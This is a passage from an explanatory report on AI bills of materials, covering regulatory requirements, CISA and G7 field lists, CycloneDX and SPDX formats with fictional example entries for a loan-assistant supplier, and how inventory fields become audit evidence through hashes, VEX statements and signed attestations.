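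| SP 800-218A | Guidance | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Development and data-provenance records | No | Yes |
| NIST's AI overlays and cybersecurity profile | Draft guidance | Nobody | Existing security records, extended to AI | No | Yes |
| M-26-05 | Binding on agencies | US agencies; producers only by contract | Software and hardware inventory; optional SBOM or attestation | Not specified for the inventory | No |
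| Federal purchasing rules for language models | Binding on agencies | US agencies; vendors by contract | Use policy; model, system or data cards | No | Yes |
| Golden Dome requirements | Binding by contract | Vendors in the programme | Bill of materials | Depends on the contract | No |
| PCI DSS 4.0 | Binding by contract | Firms that handle card data | Inventory of custom software and its components | No | No |
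| Section 524B, enforced by the FDA | Binding | Makers of connected medical devices applying to sell them | SBOM and vulnerability plan | Recommended in guidance | No |
| DORA, Article 28 | Binding | EU financial firms | Register of technology contracts | Yes, when submitted | No |
| NIS2 and Regulation 2024/2690 | Binding; the directive through national law | Essential and important entities; certain digital providers for the regulation | Asset inventory and supplier register | No | No |
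| EU AI Act, Annex IV | Binding from December 2027 for uses such as lending | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Technical documentation | No | Yes |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Binding from December 2027 | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | Technical documentation with an SBOM | Yes, for the SBOM | No |
| CERT-In guidelines 2.0 | Guidance | Nobody, unless a contract or regulator requires it | SBOM, AIBOM and other bills of materials | Recommended | Yes |

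## What an AI bill of materials records

An AI bill of materials supplements a software bill of materials, so the loan-assistant supplier must list its ordinary software and then add fields for its models and data. Cybersecurity agencies recommend which fields to include, and two open communities maintain the file formats that hold them.

### The SBOM list of 2021 and its replacement

In July 2021 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published minimum elements for a software bill of materials (SBOM). They included seven data fields: the component's supplier, name, version, other identifiers, and dependencies, plus the author of the SBOM and a timestamp.

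In July 2026, CISA and its partners replaced this list with a list of 17 fields. Three of the ten new fields record the component's hash, the algorithm that produced the hash, and the component's licence. The other seven describe the SBOM itself: its version, the name and version of its data format, the name and version of the tool that generated it, the author's digital signature, and the generation context, which is the stage of the software's life cycle at which the SBOM was made.

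In 2021, a software bill of materials (SBOM) had to cover only top-level dependencies. It should now cover every component, including the dependencies of dependencies, because tools have become good enough to find them. The Cyber Resilience Act still requires only top-level dependencies. With full coverage, a bank that does not find a library in a product's SBOM can conclude that a newly discovered flaw in that library does not affect the product.

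SBOM authors should state whether a field is empty because they do not know the information or because they are withholding it. A customer may treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential data about a component.

The 2026 list applies to AI software but adds no fields for models or datasets. CISA notes that information from model cards and data cards (descriptions of models and datasets) may be useful, and refers readers to the G7 guidance.

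### The G7 minimum elements

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group outlined its SBOM for AI in June 2025. Its experts worked out the details between August 2025 and February 2026, and the agencies published the resulting voluntary list that May. It has seven clusters:

| Cluster | Elements | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The AIBOM document itself |
| System-level properties | 9 | The AI system as a whole |
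| Models | 13 | Each model in the system |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Data used during the life of a model |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that the system runs on |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certificates and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security and operational measurements |

These add up to 50 elements, although Friedman and Leiserson give the total as 48 without a breakdown.

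All ten metadata elements have counterparts in CISA's list, but the G7 defines a dependency more broadly, to include a component that is largely derived from another. The supplier can therefore record that its loan model is derived from the open-weight base model. The generation context element suits models less well. Its suggested values are before, during and after the build (the step that makes source code executable), but the supplier's quarterly retraining produces new weights without a new build. More specific terms are allowed, so the supplier could write "after fine-tuning".

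The system cluster records the assistant's name, producer, version, components, last update and intended application area. It also records the types of input and output, how data flows between components, and how the system uses that data. From the data-flow element, a bank would see that applicants' details are sent from the supplier's servers to the commercial model. The data-usage element can link to documentation on whether the model's provider logs requests or uses them to improve the model.

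Eight of the 13 model elements identify the model: its name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer, licence, hash and hash algorithm. The other five are a description, the model's properties (such as its architecture and number of parameters), its inputs and outputs, its training methods, and links to outside documents. The hash is an improvement on ISO/IEC 42001 and Annex IV of the AI Act, neither of which requires one.

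This cluster has no separate element for the model's lineage, meaning the models it descends from. Lineage is part of the description, along with the model's capabilities and known limitations. If the supplier writes "based on a popular open model" there, the element is filled in, but a script searching for releases built on a tampered base model would have no name to match.

For each dataset, the G7 list covers the name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity and licence, plus the software and other datasets used to produce it. Provenance includes how the data was collected, cleaned and labelled. The supplier could fill in most of this from the records it keeps under A.5.32 of ISO/IEC 27001 and A.7.5 of ISO/IEC 42001. The list includes a version and date for models but not for datasets, so a supplier that adds new loan applications every quarter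 would have to tell its datasets apart by identifier and hash.

The infrastructure cluster lists the software needed to run the system and links to a hardware bill of materials if one exists. A supplier that rents its servers may well not have one.

The four security properties are the controls in place, compliance with standards, a link to the producer's security policy file, and a link to information on known vulnerabilities. The compliance element is meant for certifications related to the model or system, so it could mislead a buyer if the supplier enters an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate whose scope leaves out the team that trained the model. Adding the certificate's scope to the entry would prevent this.

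The performance indicators cover security, such as resistance to manipulation, and operations, such as uptime and response time, but not accuracy or fairness. The supplier could complete all 50 elements without revealing that its model is less accurate for applicants under 25, unless it chose to include this in the known limitations.

The working group considered another element, recording how much a system decides or does by itself, which would help a buyer estimate the damage a compromised agent could do. It recognised that autonomy matters for cybersecurity but left the element out, noting that countries may deal with the subject differently, for example through safety rules. As a result, an AIBOM could look the same for an assistant that recommends refusals and one that issues them.

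### How CycloneDX and SPDX describe models and datasets

The G7 list does not specify a file format. The two in wide use are CycloneDX, which OWASP developed, and SPDX (System Package Data Exchange), a Linux Foundation project. In *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) observe that companies often prefer SPDX for licences and provenance, and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities and automating security work.

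Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines CycloneDX 1.7, the current version. In this format, a model is a component of type "machine-learning-model", and its entry contains a machine-readable model card. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (March 2026) gives two ways to describe a dataset. A few details can go inside the model card, which suits private data or a small extract, or the dataset can have its own component, to which the model card refers. The guide recommends a separate component for most security and compliance work because it can hold a fuller history.

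Some of the guide's examples show how easily two careful authors could produce different records. One example lists each of the eight weights files of Alibaba's Qwen-7B model as data of the kind "dataset", but the guide lists another Qwen model, which fits in a single file, as a machine-learning model. A program that counted datasets would therefore include some weights files. Another example gives Qwen-7B's test score as 58.2 with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72, which cannot be right because the interval does not contain the score. CycloneDX stores all three numbers as text, so a check of the file's format would not catch the mistake.

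The guide acknowledges that its model card follows an older TensorFlow design and that the CycloneDX community plans significant improvements.

SPDX 3 groups fields by subject into profiles. Version 3.0.1 covers AI models and datasets (SPDX, 2024). The AI profile describes a model as an "AIPackage", with fields for details such as training, limitations and energy use. The Dataset profile covers collection methods, known biases and anonymisation. Separate relationship records link the packages to each other and to their licences.

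SPDX's *AI*, the page that defines the AI profile, requires every model to have exactly one declared licence and one concluded licence. The declared licence is the one the model's developer states, and the concluded licence is the one that whoever writes the SPDX file believes applies. The distinction would help the supplier if the base model's download page and its licence file listed different licences. The SPDX AI Working Group publishes a minimal example of a model entry with neither licence, so a file containing only that entry would not conform to the profile.

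SPDX (2026) released the first candidate for version 3.1 in January, for testing only. Its *News & Announcements* had listed no final version by 9 September. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes a new Service profile for cloud systems, which could record subscription terms and deployment settings. The candidate also has 76 relationship types, up from 59. Work on the second candidate includes security for AI agents.

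A contract that cites the ISO edition of SPDX (ISO/IEC 5962:2021) does not currently cover any of the AI fields, because that edition is older than the AI profile. In mid-2026, ISO was still consulting its members on a replacement based on SPDX 3.0.

| | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Component of type "machine-learning-model" | AIPackage |
| Dataset | Its own component, or details in the model card | Dataset package |
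| Link from model to dataset | Reference in the model card | Relationship record |
| Base model | Ancestor in the model's pedigree | Relationship record |
| Hosted model | Service | No dedicated profile until 3.1 |
| Formal standard | ECMA-424 | ISO draft |

CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used, machine-readable format. CycloneDX has a practical advantage for the loan assistant because it can already describe a hosted service.

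### How volunteers developed and tested the SPDX fields

The SPDX AI working group began in 2021 and held weekly online meetings that anyone could join. Rajbahadur and colleagues report that by May 2024 it had held 82 meetings with 92 participants, although only 20 people had attended more than six. The group considered 103 candidate fields, drawing on its members' expertise and existing documents such as model cards. It kept those that were relevant, that SPDX could represent and that members agreed were necessary. It made few of them compulsory because it valued wide adoption over completeness.

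The paper gives a total of 36 fields, but its separate counts of 20 for models and 18 for datasets add up to 38. Five of the model fields and six of the dataset fields are compulsory. Public consultation on two release candidates brought 20 proposed changes to the AI fields, of which the group accepted 16. SPDX 3.0 came out in April 2024.

Rajbahadur and colleagues report four tests of the fields, the first of which was a comparison with laws and ethical standards. SPDX could represent 13 of the 14 items they drew from Articles 49 and 60 of the AI Act, all except the relationship between a system and the parties involved in testing it. These articles concern registration and real-world testing, so the result does not show that SPDX covers the technical documentation in Annex IV. SPDX also covered everything they examined in US and EU rules for medical devices, but partly through free-text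 fields, which can hold almost anything.

The second test used six purposes for an AIBOM set out by a CISA-convened group, such as managing vulnerabilities and protecting intellectual property. The researchers extracted 46 requirements from eight studies on these subjects and found a place in SPDX for all of them. Two working groups reviewed the results and broadly agreed, but said that a line-by-line check would take more time.

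The third test was a set of interviews, held before SPDX 3.0 came out, with ten practitioners from outside the project who were not shown the proposed fields. SPDX could hold everything the interviewees wanted except details of configuration and deployment, which the working group had postponed to a later version.

The fourth test took place at a large multinational software company between June and September 2024. The AIBOM fields could supply everything in the company's internal ethics and legal checklists and 60% of the fields in its existing model cards. When the team tried to automatically generate AIBOMs for other companies' models, using websites and services such as Hugging Face, it could fill in 40% of the fields.

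The first three tests mainly show that SPDX has fields for the information, and people who helped design those fields did much of the comparison. The 40% figure is more useful to a company planning the work, because the company would have to find the rest by hand or leave those fields blank.

### An entry for the fine-tuned model

The following AIBOM describes the supplier's fine-tuned model and its dataset in CycloneDX 1.7. The names, versions, scores and hashes are fictional.

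```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "serialNumber": "urn:uuid:6f1c2b9e-3d47-4a80-9c15-e2b7d0845a31",
  "version": 1,
  "metadata": {
    "timestamp": "2026-10-05T09:00:00Z",
    "authors": [{ "name": "Example Supplier security team" }],
    "component": {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "bom-ref": "loan-model",
      "manufacturer": { "name": "Example Supplier" },
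      "name": "loan-model",
      "version": "2026.4",
      "purl": "pkg:generic/example-supplier/loan-model@2026.4",
      "hashes": [{
        "alg": "SHA-256",
        "content": "9c1f4e07b2a85d36e04c7f1958d3a6b271e9f0c43ab65d880f27ce91d46b13a5"
      }],
      "licenses": [{ "license": { "name": "Example Supplier customer licence" } }],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [{
          "type": "machine-learning-model",
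          "manufacturer": { "name": "Example Lab" },
          "supplier": { "name": "Example Model Hub" },
          "name": "open-base-7b",
          "version": "1.0",
          "hashes": [{
            "alg": "SHA-256",
            "content": "e5702c9b18fd46a39b3e0d75c2a4618f5d07e9b3f6128ca074be3d591ac8f062"
          }],
          "licenses": [{ "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } }]
        }],
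        "notes": "Training data of open-base-7b: unknown to Example Supplier."
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "approach": { "type": "supervised" },
          "task": "classification",
          "datasets": [{ "ref": "loan-data" }]
        },
        "quantitativeAnalysis": {
          "performanceMetrics": [
            { "type": "accuracy", "value": "0.92" },
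            { "type": "accuracy", "value": "0.84", "slice": "applicants under 25" }
          ]
        },
        "properties": [{
          "name": "cdx:ai-ml:model:parameter:tuning_method",
          "value": "sft"
        }]
      }
    }
  },
  "components": [{
    "type": "data",
    "bom-ref": "loan-data",
    "name": "past-loan-applications",
    "version": "2026-09-30",
    "hashes": [{
      "alg": "SHA-256",
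      "content": "27b8d5f1c03e9a644df17b20a95c8e3d06f2b7c9e81a5340b7d69c125e0f38a4"
    }],
    "licenses": [{ "license": { "name": "Bank data agreement, training permitted" } }],
    "data": [{
      "type": "dataset",
      "classification": "confidential",
      "sensitiveData": ["Applicants' personal and financial details"],
      "governance": {
        "owners": [{ "organization": { "name": "Example Bank" } }]
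      }
    }]
  }]
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `bomFormat`, `specVersion` | The file format and its version |
| `serialNumber`, first `version` | A unique number for this AIBOM, and its edition; a corrected file keeps the number and becomes version 2 |
| `metadata` | Information about the AIBOM, and the component it describes |
| `timestamp`, `authors` | When the supplier wrote the AIBOM, and who wrote it |
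| `components` | Other parts listed in the file, here the dataset |
| `type` | The kind of item; for a component, a model or data |
| `bom-ref` | A label by which other entries in the file can refer to this one |
| `manufacturer`, `supplier` | Who made the component, and where the company obtained it |
| `name`, later `version` | The component and its release |
| `purl` | A package URL, a standard identifier that programs can look up; "generic" means that it belongs to no particular public registry |
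| `hashes` | The algorithm and the value it produced from the file |
| `licenses` | The terms of use; Apache-2.0 is a common open-source licence |
| `pedigree` | The base model, listed as an ancestor, with a note on what the supplier does not know |
| `modelCard` | The model's training, data and results |
| `approach`, `task` | The model learned from labelled examples and sorts applications into categories |
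| `datasets` | A reference to the dataset component, "loan-data" |
| `performanceMetrics`, `slice` | Test results, and the group to which a result applies |
| `properties` | Extra details; "sft" stands for supervised fine-tuning |
| `data`, `classification`, `sensitiveData` | The kind of data, its confidentiality level and what makes it sensitive |
| `governance` | Who owns the data |

A program can search the supplier's AIBOMs for the base model's name or hash, but searching for the note about training data would be less reliable because another supplier might word the same gap differently.

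Even the name of a standard property can vary between sources. CycloneDX's list of property names includes "tuning_method", while the OWASP guide uses "tune_method" in its example. A program that looks for only one spelling would miss the other.

The entry assumes that the weights are in one file. If they were split across several, the supplier would list each file with its own hash. The entry also omits some of the G7 elements, including the author's signature, which the supplier would add last because any later edit would invalidate it.

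The prompt template and the retrieval index belong in the AIBOM for the whole assistant. The supplier can list the template as a file with a hash and the index as data with a snapshot date.

### An entry for the commercial model

The supplier has no weights file for the commercial model, so it cannot compute a hash. CycloneDX uses "services" for external APIs that software may call. The supplier could add these lines to the AIBOM of the whole assistant:

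```json
{
  "services": [{
    "bom-ref": "letter-model",
    "provider": { "name": "Example Model Provider" },
    "name": "letter-writing model",
    "version": "2026-08-14",
    "authenticated": true,
    "x-trust-boundary": true,
    "data": [{ "flow": "bi-directional", "classification": "confidential" }]
  }],
  "compositions": [{
    "aggregate": "unknown",
    "assemblies": ["letter-model"]
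  }]
}
```

The first three details after the label are the provider, the service's name and the dated version the supplier requests. The service requires authentication, and calls to it cross a trust boundary, which here means applicants' details leave the supplier's control. Confidential data flows to and from the service. The "compositions" entry records that the supplier does not know what the service contains. The supplier can add the API's address and a link to the provider's documentation.

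The training data is correctly recorded as "unknown" even if the provider is keeping it secret. CISA's distinction between unknown and withheld information depends on what the SBOM's author knows, and the supplier, who wrote this SBOM, doesn't know what the training data was. If the provider wrote an AIBOM with the same gap, the information would count as withheld.

The version in the entry is only the provider's label, so the supplier still needs its nightly test of sample letters. But a bank can at least see from the entry that the assistant depends on the service, which a list of libraries might not show.

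### Is the G7 list a usable baseline?

Friedman and Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, make three criticisms of the G7 list. First, the G7 agencies describe their minimum elements as "not mandatory", which makes them hard to treat as minimum requirements, whereas the NTIA's 2021 list set out what an SBOM needed. Second, some elements, such as security controls and input-output properties, are so open-ended that companies could not fill them in consistently without further standards work. Third, the G7 experts did not use the kind of open process that had produced agreement on SBOMs, which involved software companies, researchers and open-source developers.

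The first criticism is the weakest, because CISA's 2026 list also creates no new requirements, and a buyer can write either list into a contract. The vagueness is more serious. Under "security controls", one supplier might write "encryption and access control" while another links to a 40-page document. A bank could not tell whether the first supplier has no defence against prompt injection or did not mention the one it has.

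The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group keeps its list flexible because AI technology and the laws and policies of member countries change quickly. Particular industries or jurisdictions may also need additional elements, and existing laws or standards may already cover some of those on the list. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), an announcement from the French cybersecurity agency, also describes the G7 document as likely to change with the technology.

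These are good reasons not to write a fixed list into law, but they do not justify vague elements. The agencies could define each element precisely in one edition and revise it in the next. CISA did this when it replaced "supplier name" with "component producer" because the older term was ambiguous.

Friedman and Leiserson offer a shorter list as a starting point for discussion. It has nine basic fields for datasets and nine for models, plus five that they consider useful but harder to standardise:

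| | Datasets | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name; version or date; location | Name; version; identifiers |
| Integrity | Hash or equivalent | Hash or equivalent |
| Conditions of use | Sensitivity; licence | Licence |
| Provenance | Direct supplier; creator; supporting documents | Direct supplier; original developer; lineage; supporting documents |
| Harder to standardise | Original sources; lineage; country of origin; processing history | Role in the system |

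This list corrects two weaknesses of the G7 list by including a version for each dataset and a separate field for model lineage. It also allows for practical difficulties. For example, another reliable identifier can replace the hash for a large, changing collection such as the store of lending policies, which can be hard to hash.

Several provenance fields would be empty for the most widely used models because their developers often keep their training data secret. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields and have suppliers record the gaps, partly because visible gaps could encourage developers to disclose more.

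The shorter list is the better starting point for the loan-assistant supplier because the supplier could complete most of it from existing records. But it has no field for where data goes, so the supplier should add the G7 data-flow element. Friedman and Leiserson also acknowledge that an AIBOM cannot capture how a system behaves at a given moment. For example, an agent might start, use several outside tools and shut down within minutes without any change to the AIBOM.

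### From a list of fields to a purchasing rule

Friedman and Leiserson add sample wording that lawmakers and public buyers could adapt. One version would give an official 540 days to publish minimum elements for AIBOMs, working with a group drawn from industry, universities and civil society. The official would have to consider 21 fields but could reject any of them, which is important because they include the four dataset fields that the memo considers hard to standardise. Within another 180 days, the official would have to order a change to the purchasing rules so that contracts for AI systems include an AIBOM. Agencies could therefore wait almost two years for the requirement.

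The other version turns the memo's proposal for internal records into contract language. A contractor would keep a machine-readable SBOM and an inventory of the software, models, datasets, retrieval resources, tools and services in its AI system. The lending agency could use this wording in its next contract. The inventory would then list the commercial model as a service and the credit-bureau connector as a tool, neither of which fits easily into the 21 fields.

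Friedman and Leiserson recommend both an internal inventory and a shared AIBOM, starting with the inventory and adding the AIBOM once there is agreement on its contents. Work on a standard could drag on if no buyer is waiting for it, but if vendors only had to keep internal records, customers would have to ask them a new question each time a threat appeared. A shared AIBOM is also easier to enforce. The agency can quickly check that the file exists and is well formed, and if it later finds a model in the product that the file does not list, the omission could itself be a breach of contract.

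## Turning inventory fields into audit evidence

The AIBOM for the supplier's loan model contains a hash of the weights, but the supplier wrote the file, so an auditor who reads it learns only what the supplier claims. The claim becomes evidence when somebody checks it against something outside the file, such as the weights in production, and keeps a reliable record of the result.

### From a field to a finding

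Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the assistant is running the weights that the supplier approved in October. Getting from the hash field to an answer takes seven steps:

1. The training job records the weights file, the dataset version and the settings when it finishes.
2. It computes the hash of the weights file and writes it into the AIBOM.
3. The supplier signs the AIBOM with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key signed exactly this file.
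4. The supplier saves the signed file in append-only storage, where people can add files but cannot alter or delete them.
5. A program computes the hash of the weights in production and applies a rule, which is that it must equal the hash in the AIBOM.
6. The program records a pass or a fail, with the time and the reason for any failure.
7. The auditor reads the result, opens the signed AIBOM and repeats the comparison.

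None of the later steps will catch an error in the first. If the training job records the wrong base model, the weights will still match their hash, and the supplier will store the wrong name with a valid signature, which proves who made the statement but not that it is true.

The first step also has to start during training or building. Red Hat Research's *AI BOM for Compliance and Security* explains that developers can reliably capture many of the relevant facts, such as a model's lineage and the characteristics of its training data, only at that stage. A supplier that starts its AIBOM when the auditor asks for one will have to rely on people's memories. The Red Hat project also plans tools that test the claims in an AIBOM, such as whether a fine-tuned model descends from the parent its developer names.

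### The compliance matrix

Radanliev, Maple and colleagues (2026), in *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs*, applied these steps to particular legal and security requirements. They worked with trusted research environments, secure facilities where researchers analyse sensitive data, such as health records, and staff check the results before release. Three programs, which the paper calls agents, build the inventory. One records the software before an analysis starts, another monitors what loads during the analysis, and the third assesses which known vulnerabilities matter. All three follow fixed rules and do not learn.

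The resulting compliance matrix has eight rows. GDPR is the EU's data protection law, and VEX and ISO/IEC 20153 concern vulnerability statements.

| Requirement | Inventory fields | Check | What the auditor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 5(1)(f): integrity and confidentiality | Combined hash, storage path, timestamp | Recompute the hash and compare it with the registered one | Log of passes and failures |
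| NIST SP 800-53, AU-3 and AU-6: audit records | Session identifier, log references, link to the output | Match session identifiers with the audit logs | Cross-referenced audit trail |
| NIST SP 800-53, CM-8: inventory | Components with version and hash, dependencies, environment snapshot | Compare the inventory with a record of what loaded | Completeness report with a percentage |
| NIST SP 800-218: software provenance | Attestation, build references, supplier | Verify signatures and confirm that origin data is present | Signature report |
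| NIST SP 800-161: supply-chain risk | Supplier, licence, origin, risk notes | Check licences and known risks of each supplier | Risk profile for each component |
| ISO/IEC 27001, A.8.9 and A.8.16 | Policy version, change log, environment snapshot | Compare snapshots and confirm the policy version | Change report and mismatch alerts |
| VEX | Vulnerability statements, CVE references, evidence | Confirm that every CVE has a status based on evidence from the run | Report that flags unresolved cases |
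| ISO/IEC 20153 | The same, with advisory references | Confirm that each statement has the required structure | Structured vulnerability record |

The matrix is useful because each row names a test that somebody could run. ISO/IEC 27001 leaves the choice of test to the organisation and its auditor, and the G7 list contains no tests.

The paper's table needs work before an AI supplier can use it. Only one row cites ISO/IEC 27001. The paper's examples of components are libraries, container layers and binaries, and its component fields do not include a model's training data. The loan-assistant supplier would have to add entries for its models and datasets. A companion paper, *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026), adds a hash of the model file and a reference to its training data. It also states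 that its audit logs fulfil the audit requirements of ISO/IEC 27001, but it does not name the controls, so an auditor could not test that claim as written.

### Checking that the inventory is complete

For the CM-8 row, the system compares two lists. One is the inventory, and the other is a record of every module and shared library that loaded during the run. Radanliev and colleagues calculate three shares:

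- captured = components on both lists ÷ components that loaded
- missing = components that loaded but are not in the inventory ÷ components that loaded
- extra = components in the inventory that never loaded ÷ components in the inventory

Suppose the loan assistant loads 150 components when it runs, and its inventory lists 156, with 147 on both lists. The inventory includes 147 of the 150 loaded components (98%) and omits 3 (2%). Of its 156 entries, 9 (about 6%) are for components that did not load.

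The paper suggests that a person should investigate if, for example, more than 2% of the expected components are missing or have the wrong hash. The loan assistant would narrowly pass. But one of its three missing components could be the connector that fetches credit records, which matters far more than a library for formatting dates. The supplier should therefore also list the components that must never be missing, whatever the percentage.

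CM-8 covers everything in the system, so an extra component is not necessarily a mistake. A library that the supplier installed but did not use that day still belongs in the inventory, since an attacker might find a way to load it later.

The more serious weakness for AI is that the record of what loaded covers only modules and shared libraries. The assistant opens its weights as a data file, and the commercial model runs on another company's servers, so an inventory that omitted both models could still score 100%. The companion paper's tool also intercepts model loading, which should catch the weights. To find the commercial model, the supplier would have to compare the services in its AIBOM with outgoing network traffic.

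For an ISO/IEC 27001 audit, the completeness report belongs under control A.5.9, which the matrix does not cite. It is good evidence for that control because the list of loaded components does not come from the person who maintains the inventory.

### Comparing snapshots of the configuration

For the ISO/IEC 27001 row, the system takes three snapshots of each run: when the software environment starts, after the program has found its dependencies, and just before it writes its output. It then lists the differences. A nightly job that drafts letters to applicants might produce these:

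| Item | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text library | Version 2.1 | Version 2.1 | Version 2.1 |
| PDF library | Absent | Version 1.4 | Version 1.4 |
| Prompt template | Hash A | Hash A | Hash B |

The program downloaded a PDF library after it started, which may be normal, but the prompt template also changed while the job was running, which is unlikely to be normal. The check would fail, and the record would show which item changed and between which snapshots. The system also confirms that the run used the current version of the organisation's policy.

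The matrix labels this row "Configuration & Change Management" and cites A.8.9 and A.8.16. A.8.9 covers configuration, but A.8.16 covers monitoring, and change management falls under A.8.32. Watching for unexpected changes during a run is monitoring, so the report could still support A.8.16. But a supplier that copied the row would have no evidence filed under A.8.32.

Correcting the number also reveals that a check for approval is missing. A.8.32 procedures normally require someone to approve a change, but the snapshots show only that the template changed. To add the check, the supplier would need to link each difference between snapshots to a ticket and fail any difference without one.

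Because all three snapshots come from the same run, comparing them won't detect changes made before it. If an engineer deletes the privacy instruction from the template on Monday afternoon, all three snapshots on Monday night will contain the shortened template, and the comparison will pass. One of the paper's agents warns when the starting environment differs significantly from earlier runs, but this warning is not part of the ISO/IEC 27001 row. The supplier should compare the first snapshot with the last approved release.

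It should also keep all three snapshots. The system described in the paper permanently stores only the final, merged inventory, so an auditor could read the list of differences but not repeat the comparison.

### The combined hash

A rejected applicant might complain eight months after receiving a letter. To investigate, the supplier needs to know which prompt, settings and components produced it, and that nobody has altered the records since. The GDPR row of the matrix addresses this with one hash over four items:

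H = SHA-256(inventory + output + script + settings)

SHA-256 is a widely used method of computing hashes.

In the paper, the program stores H in the audit log and in the inventory's own metadata. H covers the inventory, so once the program writes H into the metadata, an auditor who hashes the finished file will get a different result even though nobody has tampered with it. The program and the auditor must therefore both leave the hash field out of the calculation. The supplier has to document this exclusion or keep H in a separate file. The sample AIBOM in the companion paper needs a similar rule, because its signature is inside the file it signs.

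The plus signs in the formula are also ambiguous. If the program joins the four files end to end, someone could move a line from the end of the script to the beginning of the settings without changing H. The order of the files also affects H, and the paper lists the four items in one order in the formula and another in the matrix, so two programmers could compute different values from the same files.

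A safer method is to hash each file separately and then hash the four results in a fixed order, where ‖ means joining them:

H = SHA-256(h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ h₃ ‖ h₄)

Every SHA-256 hash has the same length, so the boundaries are clear. If the supplier keeps the four separate hashes, the auditor can also see which file changed. After the supplier deletes an old letter under A.8.10, nobody can recompute its hash, but the auditor can still verify the other three files and confirm that the four stored hashes produce H.

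H does not cover the weights directly, because the inventory contains only their hash. If somebody replaces the weights file after the program has written the inventory, H will still match, so the auditor also has to recompute the hash of the weights.

### Known vulnerabilities, VEX and CSAF

A list of every CVE that matches a component in an AIBOM usually overstates the risk, because a flaw is dangerous only if an attacker can reach it. For example, the loan assistant might include a library with a flaw in its image decoder but process only text. Radanliev and colleagues repeat an estimate that about 95% of the vulnerabilities in listed components are not exploitable in the finished product. If that is right, only about ten matches in a scan of 200 need fixing. Without further information, every bank that uses the assistant would have to identify the same ten for itself.

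A VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement lets the supplier do this work once and send the answer to every customer. One common format for it is the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), from the standards consortium OASIS. OASIS (2025) announced that version 2.0 had become an international standard, ISO/IEC 20153. Its VEX profile has four statuses:

| Status | Meaning | What the author must add |
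|---|---|---|
| Known affected | These versions have the vulnerability | An action for the customer, or a statement that no fix is available or planned |
| Known not affected | The customer need not do anything | The reason why an attacker cannot exploit the vulnerability |
| Fixed | These versions contain a fix | Nothing further |
| Under investigation | The author does not know yet | Nothing further, but the result should follow in a later release |

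A supplier that reports "not affected" must give a reason, which an auditor can test. For example, if the reason is that the assistant never processes images, the auditor can try to upload one.

The matrix uses different statuses: "Not Affected", "Affected: Mitigated", "Affected: Requires Review" and "Under Investigation". "Affected: Mitigated" has no single equivalent in CSAF. If a restriction on network access blocks the attack completely, the correct CSAF status could be "known not affected", because OASIS accepts compensating controls as a reason for that status. If the restriction only makes the attack harder, the product is still affected and the restriction is a mitigation. A person has to decide which case applies before a program can convert the statement. "Affected: Requires Review" gives the customer no action to take, and the matrix has no status for fixed versions.

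The system cannot yet import the CSAF advisories that software vendors publish. It shows VEX statements to reviewers but does not block anything based on them. Its ISO/IEC 20153 row is therefore better read as a design for future checks than as evidence of conformity.

*Execution-Bound Advisory Automation for Agentic AI* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates VEX statements from records of what a system did. Its basic rule marks a vulnerability as "Affected" only if a component matches a CVE and the records show every condition an attacker would need, such as network access. Otherwise, the status is "Not Affected".

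This rule can reduce false alarms, but it treats missing evidence as evidence of safety. If the monitoring program crashes for a night, the records will contain no network connections, and the supplier could tell its customers that they are safe. The paper calls this default conservative, but in security it is risky. The status "under investigation" exists for this situation. Even complete records show only what happened, and an attacker may be able to trigger a function that no ordinary user has used.

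CSAF could also help with weaknesses that have no CVE number, because its VEX profile accepts other tracking numbers. If the supplier discovers that a fictitious employer's name produces favourable recommendations, it can give the problem its own number, list the affected model versions and advise banks to return to an earlier version. A bank whose scanner searches only for CVE numbers would miss the advisory, so the supplier should also notify its customers directly.

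### Signed attestations about builds and training

A signed attestation is a cryptographically signed, machine-readable statement about how a software or AI component was made or checked. A common format, in-toto, contains the component's hash, the type of statement and the statement itself. A build provenance statement describes which system built a file, from what source and with which instructions. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for judging how far to trust that description. Its first build level requires provenance to exist, the second requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the third also requires the service to isolate builds and keep the signing key out of reach of the build steps.

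In the LiteLLM compromise, the malicious packages matched their hashes on PyPI but had bypassed the normal release process. If LiteLLM had published signed provenance for every release, a customer who checked for it would probably have rejected the malicious packages. That protection also depends on the third level, because LiteLLM's build steps shared an environment that contained secrets. If the signing key had been there too, the attackers could have signed their own provenance.

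*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025), short for Trusted AI Bill of Materials, extends signed attestations to training, with signed and versioned entries for data, code and systems. The loan-assistant supplier would sign an entry for each bank's applications and group these entries into a data pack. Another entry would cover the training code, with its SBOM. A separate entry would describe the training system and link the data pack and code to the weights they produced. The last entry would link those weights to the code that runs them. An auditor could start with the model in production and follow the hashes back to each bank's data.

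Suppose researchers find that one version of a training library corrupts models without any warning. An ordinary scan shows only where that version is installed now, and the supplier may have removed it a year ago. TAIBOM's links would still show which weights that version helped to produce.

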